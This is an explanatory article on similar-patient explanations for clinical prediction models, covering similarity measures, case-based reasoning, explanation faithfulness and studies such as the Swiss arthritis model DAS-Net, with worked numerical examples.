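# Similar-patient explanations for clinical prediction models

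## What does it mean to explain a prediction by showing similar patients?

A similar-patient explanation supports a computer's prediction about one patient by showing earlier patients with similar records, usually along with what happened to them. Suppose an elderly man enters intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and a model uses his admission note to predict a high risk that he will die in hospital. The screen shows three earlier patients beneath the prediction, with the course of each patient's illness before admission, the drugs they took, and the examination findings. It also shows that all three died before discharge. Medical terms that their notes share with his appear in orange, and terms without a match appear in blue.

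Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, built a display much like this one from the records of a Boston hospital and asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, what they thought of it. The three deaths in the display don't show that patients like this man usually die. Hou and Wang's program picks the three closest patients among those whose outcome matches the prediction, so a prediction of death always brings up three deaths, even if most patients like him went home. In the data it picks from, roughly one in ten patients died (3,534 of 33,954). The three cases may still be worth reading.

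### From record to prediction

An electronic health record is a hospital's file of what its staff and instruments recorded about a patient. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public research database from the same Boston hospital. The database's contents are typical: measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes. The measurements include laboratory values and vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. Hospitals mostly record diagnoses, procedures and drugs as codes from standard catalogues. Some also keep signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

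A clinical sequence predictor is a model that takes such a record in chronological order and predicts an outcome or a label. The model in the opening scene is a borderline example because it takes a single note, though that note recounts a history. More typical models take a list of events. In *X-FEMR* (2026), a study of how to explain such models, each event has a medical code, a numeric value, a text field and a timestamp, and only events before a chosen prediction time count as input. The patient trajectory is this chronological record up to the prediction time. Later events are excluded because they might already contain the answer.

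Researchers then have to convert the events into a form a model can process, which they do in different ways. The ETHOS scheme, as *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, writes each patient's history as one long string of symbols, or tokens. It splits diagnosis and drug codes into meaningful parts. It replaces each continuous measurement with a token for the tenth of the training data it falls into, so two potassium results in the same tenth look identical. It also replaces exact times with tokens for the length of the gap between events. Half of the 228,508 patients in the training data have 337 tokens or fewer, while the longest history has 221,352.

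Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *NECA*, use a grid instead. For the models in their study that need a sequence, they divide the first six hours of intensive care into hourly slots and keep the last value of each measurement in each slot. When an hour has no measurement, one of their models uses the previous value or, if there is none, a typical value from the training data. This is a reasonable way to fill the grid, but it means two patients may look similar partly because of values that were never measured in either of them.

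The output is usually a probability for a given time window. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of a new organ problem, such as a kidney abnormality, within 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours after the first six hours. Other models generate possible futures. In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a model generates many continuations of the record from a starting event, such as discharge from hospital. The outcomes in these continuations are then pooled to predict, for example, whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days.

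### Finding the similar patients

The index patient is the patient the model makes the prediction about. The case base is the set of stored past patients a program can choose from, and the nearest neighbours are the patients in it at the smallest distance from the index patient. The designer decides how many neighbours to take. Hou and Wang show three, while Wang and colleagues use a hundred.

The distance between two patients' histories is hard to measure because the features of their records don't correspond one to one, as Allam, Dittberner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Patient Similarity Analysis with Longitudinal Health Data*, a review of 125 papers on the problem. One patient may have had blood drawn every four hours and another twice in a week, while a third has no lactate result. Researchers usually convert every history into a list of numbers of the same length. When a model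 learns how to do the conversion, the list is called an embedding, and a program can measure the distance between embeddings with ordinary geometry. For example, Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, turn 470 clinical variables and some summaries of earlier vital signs into 512 numbers, which individually may mean nothing to a doctor.

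Some systems instead compare the index patient with prototypes, which are representative cases or patterns that the model learns in training. Every index patient is compared with the same small set of prototypes, whereas nearest neighbours differ from patient to patient.

The idea of working from past cases is much older than embeddings. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the standard account of it as a way of solving problems by computer, and one of their examples is a physician who, having examined a patient, is reminded of another from two weeks ago and takes over the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into four steps:

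- **Retrieve** the most similar past case or cases.
- **Reuse** what those cases contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
- **Revise** the proposal by testing it, and repair it if it fails.
- **Retain** whatever is likely to help with later problems, by adding it to the case base.

The display in the opening scene performs only retrieval. The prediction already exists when the search begins, so the software doesn't reuse the cases to make it. Any reuse is done by the clinician, when she considers whether the three patients' outcomes bear on the man in front of her. Revision is also her job. Retention doesn't occur, because the case base is a fixed collection of stays from 2001 to 2012 and the man's outcome is never added to it.

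Wang and colleagues go one step further and let the software do the reusing. For each index patient their program finds 100 neighbours and computes, for every time horizon *H*, the share of them who had the event by then:

*z(H)* = (number of neighbours with an event within *H* hours) / 100

If 30 of the 100 neighbours had a new kidney abnormality within 12 hours, the predictor takes 0.30 as an input alongside the patient's own measurements. The neighbours' outcomes are therefore used to make the prediction, unlike in Hou and Wang's display, though the two systems could look much the same on a screen.

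Aamodt and Plaza might not have recognised either as typical case-based reasoning. They expected a case to be rich in content and a system to adapt an old solution to new circumstances, usually with help from general knowledge such as a model of anatomy. They used a separate name, instance-based reasoning, for methods that compare simple lists of features, and noted that such methods need many instances to make up for the missing background knowledge. Retrieval by embedding is closer to instance-based reasoning, and a clinician cannot tell from the distance between two lists of numbers why two patients count as alike.

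### Explaining after the fact

A post hoc explanation is produced after a prediction by a separate step that played no part in making it. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, illustrate the example-based kind with house prices. A neural network predicts a price accurately but gives no reasons. A second program searches the same data for houses with similar features and shows the user that they sold for about the same amount. Drawing on earlier work, Keane and Kenny distinguish between explaining how a system reached its answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. The similar houses help the user judge whether the price is plausible. Whether they also reveal anything about the network's calculation depends on how the second program chose them.

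An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the prediction. Keane and Kenny propose extracting the weight the network gives each feature and using those weights in the search, so that it finds patients who are similar in the features that influenced the network's prediction. Hou and Wang tie the search less closely to the model being explained. They train a language model on mortality prediction and textual similarity, then use its embeddings to find neighbours for a different model's prediction. They acknowledge that researchers have questioned whether explanations obtained this way are faithful.

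Feature attribution, the most common alternative, scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. One widely used method, LIME, alters the patient's record in many small ways, runs the altered copies through the original model, and fits a simple model to the results. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023) gives the formula: for a patient *x*, choose the simple model *g* that minimises

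*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates it among records close to *x* (the term *π*ₓ sets how close), and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. So LIME at least has faithfulness as one of its goals, however well or badly it does in practice. A plain nearest-neighbour search has no term like *L*. It will return the closest patients whether or not the predictor treats them as alike.

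The usual complaint about feature attribution is that clinicians can't do much with it. According to *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a ranked list of variables, even a mathematically faithful one, does not give clinicians the account of the illness they use to check a prediction. Rationales written by language models do give such an account. In Hou and Wang's version, GPT-4 receives the admission note and gives three reasons for and three against the predicted outcome. But GPT-4 did not make the prediction, and its fluent rationale is not based on a past patient whose record a reader could look up. Language models can also be combined with similar-patient retrieval, as in *MED-COPILOT* (2026), an assistant that draws on both medical guidelines and similar patients' records.

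### Do clinicians already think this way?

People usually justify showing past patients by saying that doctors already reason from remembered cases. Hou and Wang write that historical cases closely mirror how practitioners rely on experience, and Aamodt and Plaza counted psychological plausibility among the foundations of their approach.

There is decent evidence for the psychological part. Norman and Brooks (1997), in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, report that in dermatology, similarity to a particular earlier example accounts for about 30% of diagnosis. A later review of studies mostly from the same research programme, *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning* (2007), also finds the effect in psychiatry and ECG reading, among both novices and specialists. But similarity to earlier examples leaves much of diagnosis unexplained. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive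 psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe several rival accounts of what doctors store in memory, including individual patients, a typical picture of each disease, and an "illness script", which is a mental scenario of how a disease arises and what follows from it. They think some of these probably coexist.

Even if doctors reason from remembered cases, it doesn't follow that displaying cases will help them. The 2007 review describes recall of a past case as rapid and probably closed to introspection. A doctor on the ward would instead be deliberately reading about three patients she has never met, picked by a program using a criterion she can't see. That might engage the same skill, or it might equally just give her more to read. Keane and Kenny caution that the supposedly natural transparency of cases has not always been tested extensively with users.

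Similar cases can also mislead. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) had 62 internal medicine residents judge a set of cases and then diagnose new ones, some of which resembled the earlier diseases but had a different diagnosis. Overall, having seen a look-alike did not increase wrong diagnoses of the earlier disease. Among residents who knew less about telling the diseases apart, such errors rose from an average of 0.61 to 0.97 out of four cases, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The more knowledgeable residents showed no such rise. The study used written cases rather than a computer display, so the result transfers only loosely, but it suggests that the benefit of a similar case could depend a good deal on how much the clinician knows about the diseases.

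Another argument appeals to clinicians' working habits rather than their memory. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on clinical interfaces in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, and they treat comparing a patient with a cohort as an established convention among clinicians. If they are right, this favours a summary of many neighbours at least as much as a close look at three. Either way, the claim that similar-patient explanations suit clinicians because clinicians think in cases is a hypothesis that studies can test.

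### Three questions that are easy to run together

Keane and Kenny note that explaining a prediction by neighbours works only under several conditions, including that the search is faithful to the network, that the neighbours relate to the new case in a simple enough way, and that the user has enough expertise to see the connection. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For clinical predictions, it helps to ask three questions about any retrieved patient.

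A patient shown as similar may not really be so. Two notes can share a drug list and a cardiac arrest but describe people with very different prospects. Notes can also describe nearly the same event in different words, and one of Hou and Wang's participants thought more consistent language would bring up better matches. Similarity is hard to check because, as Hou and Wang found when they trained their retrieval model, labelled data on which patients are alike in meaning are lacking.

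The similar patients shown to a user may not have influenced the prediction. In Hou and Wang's display they did not, because the predictor never received them. The answer is less clear for the system of Shafiq and colleagues, whose predictor receives an average of the embeddings of the three nearest past encounters, without their outcomes. When they replaced these neighbours with random patients, the model's average AUROC fell by 0.97 points. (AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a patient who will have the outcome above one who won't.) So the neighbours contribute something on average, though a further test did not establish that the benefit held across individual tasks (*p* = 0.067). These results don't show how much the three neighbours affected the prediction for a particular patient, and the averaging makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one neighbour.

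Seeing a similar patient might help a clinician even if that patient had nothing to do with the prediction, because an old case can remind her of a treatment or a complication she had not considered. Showing a patient who did drive the prediction can do harm if the prediction is wrong and the resemblance makes it more convincing. Hou and Wang asked clinicians whether they found the cases understandable or trustworthy, which gives useful information about the display. Finding out whether the display improves care requires comparing the decisions clinicians make with it and without it.

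## How does a system decide that two patient histories are alike?

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and its level rises when they work less well. Suppose an index patient's creatinine rose from 1.0 to 2.0 milligrams per decilitre over two days. The case base holds two candidates whose creatinine also rose over two days, from 1.9 to 2.0 in patient A and from 1.0 to 2.1 in patient B.

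A program that compares only the last values finds a difference of 0.0 for A and 0.1 for B, so it returns A. A program that compares both readings and adds up the differences gets 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it returns B. Most doctors would probably prefer B, because the index patient and B have both just lost a good deal of kidney function, whereas A's kidneys were already working poorly when the record began.

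Much of the research on patient similarity is about what to keep from a record and how much weight to give it. In *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and Lee (2017) found 22 studies that predicted outcomes from similar patients, 18 of them by looking for neighbours. They listed new similarity measures among the gaps in the field. Most of the many measures that have appeared since compare summaries of two histories, align the histories event by event, compare embeddings, or learn from examples what should count as similar. Some systems combine several of these methods.

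### Comparing summaries

The simplest approach reduces each history to a fixed list of features, such as the lowest blood pressure and the last creatinine, and adds up the differences. For patients *x* and *y*, with features numbered *j*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ|

The weighted Manhattan distance multiplies the absolute difference in each feature *j* by a weight *w*ⱼ, which sets how much that feature counts, and adds the results. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, a study of patients having back surgery, uses this distance to rank earlier patients. The Euclidean distance squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. With either distance, the designer normally has to rescale the features first, because otherwise a platelet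 count in the hundreds would outweigh a creatinine of 2.

Someone also has to choose how much weight each kind of data gets. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (Kim and Dubin, 2026) describes an earlier system that gave age and sex weights of 0.1 each, and laboratory tests and diagnoses weights of 0.4 each. Its designers had tried three sets of weights and kept the one that predicted best.

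A distance of this kind ignores whatever the summary leaves out, and common summaries leave out order. The index patient and patient A have the same last creatinine and the same highest creatinine, so on those two features they are identical. A designer can repair this by adding a feature for change. The program of Wang and colleagues compares patients on 27 indicators. One is positive if creatinine went above 1.5 (or if urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, went above 30). Another is positive if creatinine got worse, by this rule:

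last value > 1.1 × first value + 0.05

The index patient meets the rule, since 2.0 is more than 1.15, and so does B. Patient A does not, since 2.0 is less than 2.14. B therefore matches the index patient on both indicators, while A matches on only one. However, yes-or-no indicators ignore degree, so a creatinine of 1.6 and a creatinine of 6.0 both count as abnormal.

### Aligning two sequences

Another option is to keep the whole series of readings and compare them one by one. The difficulty is that one patient may have four readings and another forty. Dynamic time warping, a method also used to align recordings of speech, deals with this by letting one reading in a series match several in the other, so long as the matches stay in order. Sana, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support*, set out the calculation. For series *t* and *s*, the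 program fills in a table cell by cell:

*C*(*i*, *j*) = |*t*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| + min[*C*(*i*−1, *j*), *C*(*i*, *j*−1), *C*(*i*−1, *j*−1)]

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest total cost of matching the first *i* readings of one patient with the first *j* of the other, and the last cell of the table gives the distance. Suppose the laboratory had tested patient B four times, with results of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.1. The first three match the index patient's 1.0 at no cost and the last matches the 2.0 at a cost of 0.1, so the total is 0.1. For patient A the total is 0.9, because the best available match for the index patient's 1.0 is 1.9.

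Warping ignores how quickly values change. If B's creatinine had taken two years to double instead of two days, the total would still be 0.1, although a sudden kidney injury and a slow decline are different illnesses. Designers can limit how far the matching may stretch, but they must then decide how much stretching is medically reasonable. The method is also slow, because it has to compute a separate table for every pair of patients.

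Sana and colleagues spread the work of comparing patients over several computers. They took 4,418 patients with heart and vascular disease from an older release of the Boston intensive-care records and used 18 series per patient, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose. Their program first groups patients by background data such as age and weight. Within the index patient's group, it then finds the single nearest patient on each series separately and takes a majority vote on the diagnosis. The votes can therefore come from up to 18 different patients, none of whom has to resemble the index patient overall. Some of the series record equipment settings, such as alarm limits for heart rate and breathing and the breathing rate set on the ventilator. On those series, one patient can be another's nearest neighbour because staff set the equipment alike.

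For lists of codes, the corresponding tool is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. If one patient's record runs "heart failure, kidney injury, dialysis" and another's runs "heart failure, dialysis", the distance is 1. The program fills in the same kind of table, with a fixed charge for each edit:

*E*(*i*, *j*) = min[*E*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *E*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *E*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c*]

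where *c* is 0 if the two codes are the same and 1 if they differ. In this plain form, replacing one kidney code with a near-synonym costs as much as replacing it with a broken wrist, and the time between events doesn't count at all. Refinements exist for both problems. Allam and colleagues describe a version that takes account of the time between events, whose designers used it to work out which chemotherapy protocol a breast cancer patient had followed, by aligning her history with known protocols.

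The same idea extends to free text. Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, worked with 152,552 records of 4,267 Czech breast cancer patients, about 36 per patient. They turn each note into a list of 50 or 200 numbers and stack the lists in date order, giving each patient a table with one row per note. To compare two patients, one of their methods calculates how similar every note of the first is to every note of the second. It then looks for the path with the highest average similarity from the pair of first notes to the pair of last notes. They call this an edit distance but say it is very close to dynamic time warping. Two patients' notes about starting chemotherapy can match even if one is the fifth in its file and the other the twelfth.

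### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings all have the same length, so they need no alignment. The two usual measures are the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between embeddings *u* and *v*, and the cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them:

L1(*u*, *v*) = Σₘ |*u*ₘ − *v*ₘ|

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σₘ *u*ₘ*v*ₘ / (√Σₘ *u*ₘ² · √Σₘ *v*ₘ²)

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* uses cosine similarity to compare embeddings of children with heart disease. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' magnitude. For example, if the index patient's creatinine rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and patient C's rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the raw values form the pairs (1.0, 2.0) and (0.5, 1.0). Their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible, because both patients' creatinine doubled. But C ends at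 a normal level and the index patient does not.

Kim and Dubin give an odder case, in which three patients have the feature lists (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 2). The first and third patients match exactly on two of the three features, while the first and second match on only one. Yet the cosine similarity is higher for the first and second (0.894) than for the first and third (0.745).

With learned embeddings, the choice between these formulas probably matters less than what the embedding contains. An embedding may leave out details that didn't help the model in training. It could place the index patient next to A or next to B, depending on whether the rise in creatinine helped predict the model's training target.

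### Learning what counts as similar

Instead of fixing the weights by hand, a designer can supply examples and let a program find weights that fit them. The general name for this is metric learning. A standard form is the generalised Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x* − *y*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *y*)]

*M* is a table of weights with one entry for every pair of features. If only the diagonal entries are nonzero, the measure is a weighted Euclidean distance. The other entries account for correlated features, such as creatinine and urea nitrogen, so that one kidney problem doesn't count twice. Allam and colleagues describe several studies in which one group asked physicians to label patients, then chose *M* to put patients with the same label close together and patients with different labels far apart. A system from the same line of work updates the measure as physicians give feedback. Such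 a measure can include whatever the physicians noticed, but it can be no more consistent than they were, and their time is expensive.

Outcomes are cheaper, because the hospital has already recorded them. Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, train embeddings with a formula called the soft nearest neighbour loss. For patient *i*, with embedding *z*ᵢ, it is

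lossᵢ = −log [ Σ(same outcome) exp(−*d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/*T*) / Σ(everyone else) exp(−*d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/*T*) ]

The top sum runs over the other patients *j* who had the same outcome as patient *i*, and the bottom sum runs over all other patients *k*. Each term shrinks as the patient's distance from *i* grows, and *T* controls how fast. The fraction is the share of patient *i*'s total closeness that comes from patients with the same outcome. The loss is 0.22 when that share is 80% and 1.61 when it is 20%. Training adjusts the embedding to lower the average loss, which pulls patients with the same outcome together.

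Kim and Dubin use outcomes more simply. They fit a regression model that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero, then use the size of the remaining coefficients as weights in the cosine formula. Predictors with no apparent bearing on the outcome therefore don't affect which patients count as similar.

Some statisticians prefer not to use outcomes to define similarity. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* has experts choose the features, on the grounds that the index patient has no outcome yet during the search. This doesn't seem decisive, because the weights come from past patients, whose outcomes are known, and the program needs only the index patient's features to apply them. A better reason for caution is that similarity trained on outcomes ignores every difference that doesn't affect the outcome. A young man with a severe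 infection and an old woman with heart failure might count as similar because both are likely to die. That is fine for a forecast, but it will puzzle a doctor who expects to read about a patient with the same disease.

### A full system: arthritis in Switzerland

Trottet, Allam and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases*, combined several of these ideas in a model called DAS-Net. They started with the 19,267 patients in the Swiss national registry of inflammatory joint diseases. After excluding those with no medication records or fewer than three scored visits, they had 10,589 patients and 79,872 sets of clinical measurements, with 31 features in all.

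The model predicts how active the disease will be at a coming visit, on one of two scores. Doctors usually record the DAS28 for rheumatoid arthritis and the ASDAS for arthritis that mainly affects the spine. The input is everything in the record up to 15 days before the visit, and the model processes it in steps:

1. Four small networks, or encoders, convert the raw entries into lists of numbers. There is one each for clinical measurements, medications, questionnaires filled in by patients, and demographic data.
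2. For each of the three record types that change over time, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the entries in order. An LSTM is a neural network that updates a running summary with each new entry, so the order of events can affect the result.
3. The model takes a weighted average of each LSTM's outputs, then a weighted average across the record types. It learns both sets of weights.
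4. It appends the time until the visit in question. The result is the patient's embedding.
5. Two further networks turn the embedding into a forecast, one for each score.

Each type of record has its own encoder because the records have different dates. A blood test, a new prescription and a questionnaire may fall in three different months, so a single merged table would consist mostly of missing values that would have to be filled in.

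Trottet and colleagues find similar patients using the embeddings without the forecasting networks. They measure the L1 distance from the index patient's embedding to every embedding in the training data, take the 50 closest, and average those neighbours' next scores to make the forecast. They tested this on the fifth of patients they had held out from training. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

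| Source of the forecast | ASDAS | DAS28 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nearest patients by DAS-Net embedding | 0.506 | 0.966 |
| 50 nearest patients by raw features | 0.681 | 1.218 |
| Random patients | 0.915 | 1.863 |
| The patient's own last score | 0.842 | 1.475 |
| DAS-Net's own forecast | 0.510 | 0.965 |

Searching by embedding instead of raw features cut the error by about a quarter for the ASDAS and a fifth for the DAS28. The gain looks smaller in DAS28 points. The typical error fell from about 1.1 to just under 1.0, on a scale where the average in this registry is 3.1 and Trottet and colleagues count anything above 2.6 as active disease. Predictions from the neighbours were also as accurate as the full model's. This is not very surprising, because the embedding is the last thing the model computes before its forecast, so patients with similar embeddings will usually get similar forecasts.

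Each neighbour is a patient at one point in time. Each person contributes an embedding for every visit the model predicts, and the described procedure does not prevent one person from supplying several of the 50 neighbours.

Trottet and colleagues also measured how closely the neighbours match the index patient on each feature. For a numerical feature, they take the absolute difference between the index patient's value and her neighbours' average, then average this over all test patients. They divide by the feature's standard deviation to make features comparable. The disease activity scores ASDAS and DAS28 scored 0.24 and 0.25, against 0.41 for the number of painful joints (out of 28), 0.71 for the patient's own rating of her pain that day and 0.76 for body weight. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, neighbours picked at random would give about 0.8. The neighbours are therefore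 close to the index patient in disease activity, but hardly closer in weight than randomly chosen patients would be.

For categories, the measure is how much more common the index patient's category is among her neighbours than in the training data. Men make up 29% of the training data and 46% of male patients' neighbours. This is a large increase, but a man still has more female neighbours than male ones on average. Smokers make up 23% of the training data and only 27% of smokers' neighbours. Yet all the neighbours of one example patient, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who smoked, were also women who smoked. Averages over the whole registry are therefore a poor guide to what a particular patient's neighbours have in common.

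The measure for numerical features can also be misleading, because it compares the index patient with the average of her neighbours. If her DAS28 is 4, and half her neighbours have a score of 2 and half have 6, the measure gives a perfect match. Showing the spread of the neighbours' scores would make the mismatch visible.

### How many neighbours?

Trottet and colleagues settled on 50 neighbours because that number gave the lowest error on validation data, which are patients set aside for making such choices. Any choice of *k* is a compromise. With few neighbours, chance has a large influence. If one in ten patients like this one has a complication, three neighbours will include no complication at all 73% of the time (0.9³). The standard error of the share among *k* neighbours is roughly

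√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

where *p* is the true risk. For a risk of 10% this comes to about 4 percentage points with 50 neighbours and 3 with 100. But the hundredth neighbour is less like the index patient than the third, and an unusual patient may not have a hundred good matches in the whole case base. Adding more neighbours then makes the estimate steadier while drawing it towards the average patient.

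Researchers have chosen how many similar patients to use in quite different ways. In the back-surgery study, surgeons and computer scientists agreed on 50 after discussion, to balance close matches against a representative sample of outcomes. Wang and colleagues used 100 without tuning the number. Pham and colleagues pass 1,024 past patients to their predictor when the dataset is large. Kim and Dubin instead choose a proportion of the case base and fit a separate regression model to it for each index patient. In their simulations, the best proportion was 60% when one patient in ten had the outcome and 10% when half did. In real intensive-care data, it was 20%. The nearest 60% of a hospital's patients would not be "similar" in the ordinary sense, so how many cases to show a doctor is a separate question from what proportion is best for training a model.

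### Similar for which outcome?

*Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, a review of the cancer literature, concludes that patient similarity depends on context, including the purpose of the comparison and the views of the experts involved. When a system learns similarity from outcomes, which patients count as alike depends on the outcome it is trained to predict. In the creatinine example, a measure trained to predict whether the next reading will be above 1.5 could treat all three patients as alike, since all of them are already well above it. A measure trained to predict whether kidney function will recover should separate A from the other two.

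Pham and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each outcome and each dataset. They compared the neighbours found with these embeddings to those found by Euclidean distance on the raw features, using the Boston records (MIMIC-IV) and eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals. Their features were summaries such as the mean and maximum, so the results concern how to train similarity, not how to handle sequences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when patients who have the outcome rank near the top. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the proportion of patients who have the outcome.

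| Outcome and data | Raw features | Trained embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.391 | 0.507 |
| Ventilator pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 0.213 | 0.250 |
| Urinary infection, MIMIC-IV | 0.209 | 0.260 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.314 | 0.711 |
| Urinary infection, eICU | 0.056 | 0.155 |

The trained embedding did better on every task, though by very different amounts. The soft nearest neighbour loss alone contributed little, raising the score for sepsis only from 0.391 to 0.394 in one database and from 0.314 to 0.325 in the other. Most of the gain came from having the encoder learn to weight each patient's features and from sampling patients with rare outcomes as often as the rest during training. The sampling change made the largest difference of any single step.

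They also checked the neighbours directly, by counting what share had the same outcome as the index patient. They call this purity:

purity = (number of neighbours with the index patient's outcome) / *k*

Training raised purity for sepsis. For urinary infection and ventilator pneumonia, every method reached only modest purity, and Pham and colleagues suggest that because these outcomes are rare, better embeddings cannot raise purity past a certain limit. A clinician using the same software would thus see a more mixed group of neighbours for urinary infection than for sepsis.

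### Which measure works best?

Allam and colleagues found no consensus on method in 2020, and more recent comparisons haven't produced one. Those comparisons suggest that the choice of formula often matters less than the choice of information to put into it.

In Kim and Dubin's simulated data, where only 10 of 20 predictors were related to the outcome and one patient in ten had it, their outcome-weighted cosine reached an AUPRC of 0.776, compared with 0.633 for plain cosine, 0.676 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.588 for Euclidean distance. However, its predicted probabilities were further from the observed rates than those from plain cosine. In real intensive-care data the gain nearly vanished, with 0.465 for the weighted version and 0.456 for the plain one, and wide, overlapping intervals around both. A likely reason is that the real dataset had little noise to remove. Its predictors were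 age, sex, three vital signs and an established severity score, all included because they were already thought relevant.

Wang and colleagues kept the formula fixed and changed the features. They predicted a drop in consciousness, defined as a score of 12 or lower on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate how responsive a patient is. Matching patients on the 27 abnormality indicators gave an AUPRC of 0.550, compared with 0.534 for laboratory variables, 0.416 for vital signs and 0.338 for age and sex. Randomly chosen neighbours gave 0.446.

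Matching on age and sex appeared to make neighbours less informative than picking them at random, a surprising result that may have a technical cause. Training patients of the same age and sex have almost the same list of neighbours, but the program leaves each patient out of their own list. A patient who had the event therefore gets a slightly lower event rate than a matching patient who didn't. A predictor can learn this backwards pattern, which fails on new patients. Computing the rates on separate portions of the training data would have reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. The broad ordering is still informative, although the feature sets also differ in how much they contribute to the prediction.

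The evidence for alignment is mixed. One study in Allam and colleagues' review found that converting electrocardiograms into strings of symbols and comparing the strings by Euclidean distance worked better than dynamic time warping on the raw signal. In another, predictions of death in intensive care based on neighbours found by time warping were worse than those from a single model trained on all patients.

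Zelina and colleagues made the most direct test by comparing methods with clinicians' judgments. They chose ten typical patients and five others to compare with each. Three clinicians rated the similarity of every pair from 0 to 10 in ten categories, such as treatment, medication and family history. The researchers tried 42 combinations of methods and checked how well each one's ranking agreed with the clinicians', on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The best time-ordered method averaged 0.29. A method that pairs each note with its best match regardless of order averaged 0.30, and one based on a correlation between whole tables of notes averaged 0.31. With only five patients in each ranking, differences this small don't show that any of the three is better. The time-ordered method took 140 minutes to compare all the patients, while the other two took 15 and 3.5 minutes.

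The differences between categories were far larger. One of the best combinations scored 0.62 for type of treatment, 0.15 for medication and 0.05 for social history. Clinical notes mostly document treatment, so a program that compares notes tends to find patients with similar treatment, whichever formula it uses. The reference standard was also part of the problem, because the three clinicians agreed poorly with one another about which patients were alike in social history, allergies and side effects.

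## Are the retrieved patients the reason for the prediction?

Suppose a model gives a woman with pneumonia a 40% risk of dying in hospital, and the screen shows five earlier patients who closely resemble her. One way to test whether those five are the reason for the 40% is to delete them from the case base and run the prediction again. If the result is still 40%, the model didn't use them.

In many similar-patient explanations, the retrieved patients are not the reason for the prediction, because the search is designed to start only after the prediction is finished. These patients may still be informative, since a search can find patients whom the model handles in the same way as the current one. Designs vary widely in how closely the cases are tied to the prediction, from using an unrelated search program to computing the prediction from the cases themselves.

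### Searching with a separate model

Hou and Wang's display uses one model to make the prediction and another to find similar patients, and the two may rely on different features. The predictor might have put the woman at high risk because of her failing kidneys, while the search model matched her on pneumonia and antibiotics. A doctor who reads about five patients with pneumonia would then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the pneumonia explains the risk, and nothing in the display would alert the doctor to the mistake.

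### Searching inside the predictor

Caruana and colleagues proposed a closer link in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods* (1999), using the trained model itself as the distance measure. A neural network passes a record through hidden layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, before it produces an output. A program can store one hidden layer's values for every training patient and then find the patients whose values are closest to the index patient's. Two patients count as similar if these values are close, even if their records look different to a doctor. The search in DAS-Net, the Swiss arthritis model, works this way.

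The patient closest to the index patient in a hidden layer may still not be the one with the most similar model output. Suppose the layer has two numbers, and the risk score is three times the first, while the second has no effect. The index patient is at (1, 1), so her score is 3. Patient P is at (1, 2) and patient Q is at (1.5, 1). Q is nearer, at a distance of 0.5 against 1, so the search returns Q first. But Q's score is 4.5, while P's is 3, the same as the index patient's. Weighting each number by its effect on the output would fix this, similar to what Keane and Kenny propose for input features.

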